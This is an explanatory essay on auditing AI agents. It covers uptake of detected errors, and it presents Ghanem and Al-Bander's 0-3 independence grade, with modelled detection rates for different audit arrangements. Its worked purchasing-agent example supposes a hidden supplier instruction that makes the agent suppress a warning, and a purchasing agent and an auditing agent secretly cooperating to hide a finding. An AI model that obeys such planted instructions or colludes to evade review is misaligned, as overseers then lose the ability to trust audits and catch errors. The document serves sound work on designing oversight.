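A sample used to measure uptake, meaning how often detected errors get corrected, has to include successful runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In a third of them, an error was detected but the response never removed it. This doesn't show that uptake is zero, because the sample excluded any run that a correction had saved.

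All of these measurements depend on someone knowing which errors to plant or look for. Finding other kinds of error requires random rechecks of approved work, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

### A grade for independence

Outsiders usually cannot run these tests, but they may be able to find out how a review is arranged. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading the arrangement from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the reviewer, what the reviewer shares with the reviewed system, and who could have altered the evidence undetected.

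| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What it shares with the reviewed system | Who could secretly alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The reviewed system or its operators | Model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the reviewed system |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
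| 2 | An outside organisation that the reviewed one pays | At most a cloud provider | The provider, by inventing records before logging them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component and no data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis scores. If an auditor appointed by a regulator used the audited company's own model and relied on that model's account of its actions, the auditor would score 3, 0 and 0, and therefore get 0 overall. If a company will not disclose what its systems are built on, the score on the second axis cannot be higher than 1. A coding agent that starts a helper on the same model and tells it what to read would get 0 on all three axes.

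Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an imaginary purchasing agent that compares orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags anything that does not match. They consider four faults:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning
- a supplier sends a duplicate invoice with different payment details
- an operator rewrites the log of warnings afterwards
- the purchasing agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to hide a finding

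They then calculate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the purchasing agent missed:

chance = team reports the finding × reviewer catches the fault × evidence survives (1 or 0)

In the internal audit, a second team runs another agent from the same model family on the provider's ordinary logs. An assumed 90% of the purchasing agent's misses have a cause that also affects the second agent. The second agent catches nearly all of the rest, or 9.9% of all misses. The internal team is assumed to report 60% of what it finds, so the chance that the audit catches and reports a miss is 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, for the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. The chance is zero for the other two faults, because ordinary logs can be rewritten without leaving a trace.

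The best of the three main arrangements combines an outside firm using a different vendor's model, a fixed-rule check of the invoices, and records that secure hardware protects from alteration. The next table adds two mixed arrangements and lists the three grades in the same order as above.

| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
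| The agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| External, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 29.2% |
| Internal, different technology, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| External, different technology, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 83.7% |

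All these percentages are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured on a real system. The 5.9% could be anything from 2.0% to 15.7% within a range that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible. The result for hidden instructions in the last row falls from 77.3% to 45.8% if the fixed-rule check makes the audit no better at finding them. The model also leaves out errors that the human auditors would find themselves. It ignores false alarms too, so more auditing can never look worse.

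The comparison between arrangements is more informative than the individual numbers. An outside firm that uses the audited company's model family does far worse on three of the four faults than an internal team with different technology. That ordering depends on the assumption that models from the same family share most of their misses. The assumption would be worth testing before a company paid for such an audit.

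### Whether the weakest axis should set the grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander justify taking the minimum by considering somebody who wants an undeserved pass. That person needs to defeat only one axis, since an auditor they control will sign anything and falsified records will mislead an honest auditor. This is a good argument where deliberate cheating is the main concern, but it is weaker for ordinary mistakes, which are not aimed at the weakest axis.

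A more basic objection is that a 2 on one axis need not be worth the same as a 2 on another. If somebody split one level of control into two, some audits' overall grades would change even though the audits had not. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this, and their own results illustrate it. The internal team with different technology gets a grade of 1 and finds at least 51.6% of each fault. An audit with a 2 on every axis gets a higher grade but finds only 45.8% of three of the faults.

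Other ways of combining the axes also have problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules across all 64 combinations of grades to see how often each gave an audit more or less credit than its worst result in the model deserved.

| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |

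The average is clearly unsuitable, because two strong axes can hide a useless one. The choice between the minimum and the product is closer. The product ranked the audits slightly better, but it had an advantage because the model itself works by multiplying. Still, multiplying reflects the fact that several mediocre steps in a review can be much worse together than the weakest of them, which the minimum leaves out. In the worked example of 1,000 errors, the smallest factor was 33.6%, but the review stopped only 13% of the errors.

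The lowest of the three grades is therefore a reasonable warning about where an audit is weakest, but not a reasonable forecast of how many errors it will find. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades alongside the lowest, which removes much of the objection. They describe the minimum grades they propose for high-risk systems as placeholders until somebody has measured real audits.

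One proposed measurement is to plant the same faults in test agents and have reviewers with different degrees of separation look for them. Each panel would need at least three reviewers, because results from pairs cannot show why reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose that one reviewer misses 10% of faults and that two reviewers both miss 4.9%. Some faults may defeat every reviewer of that kind, or faults may just vary in how hard they are to find. With nine reviewers, 4.6% of faults would still escape under the first explanation and 0.9% under the second.
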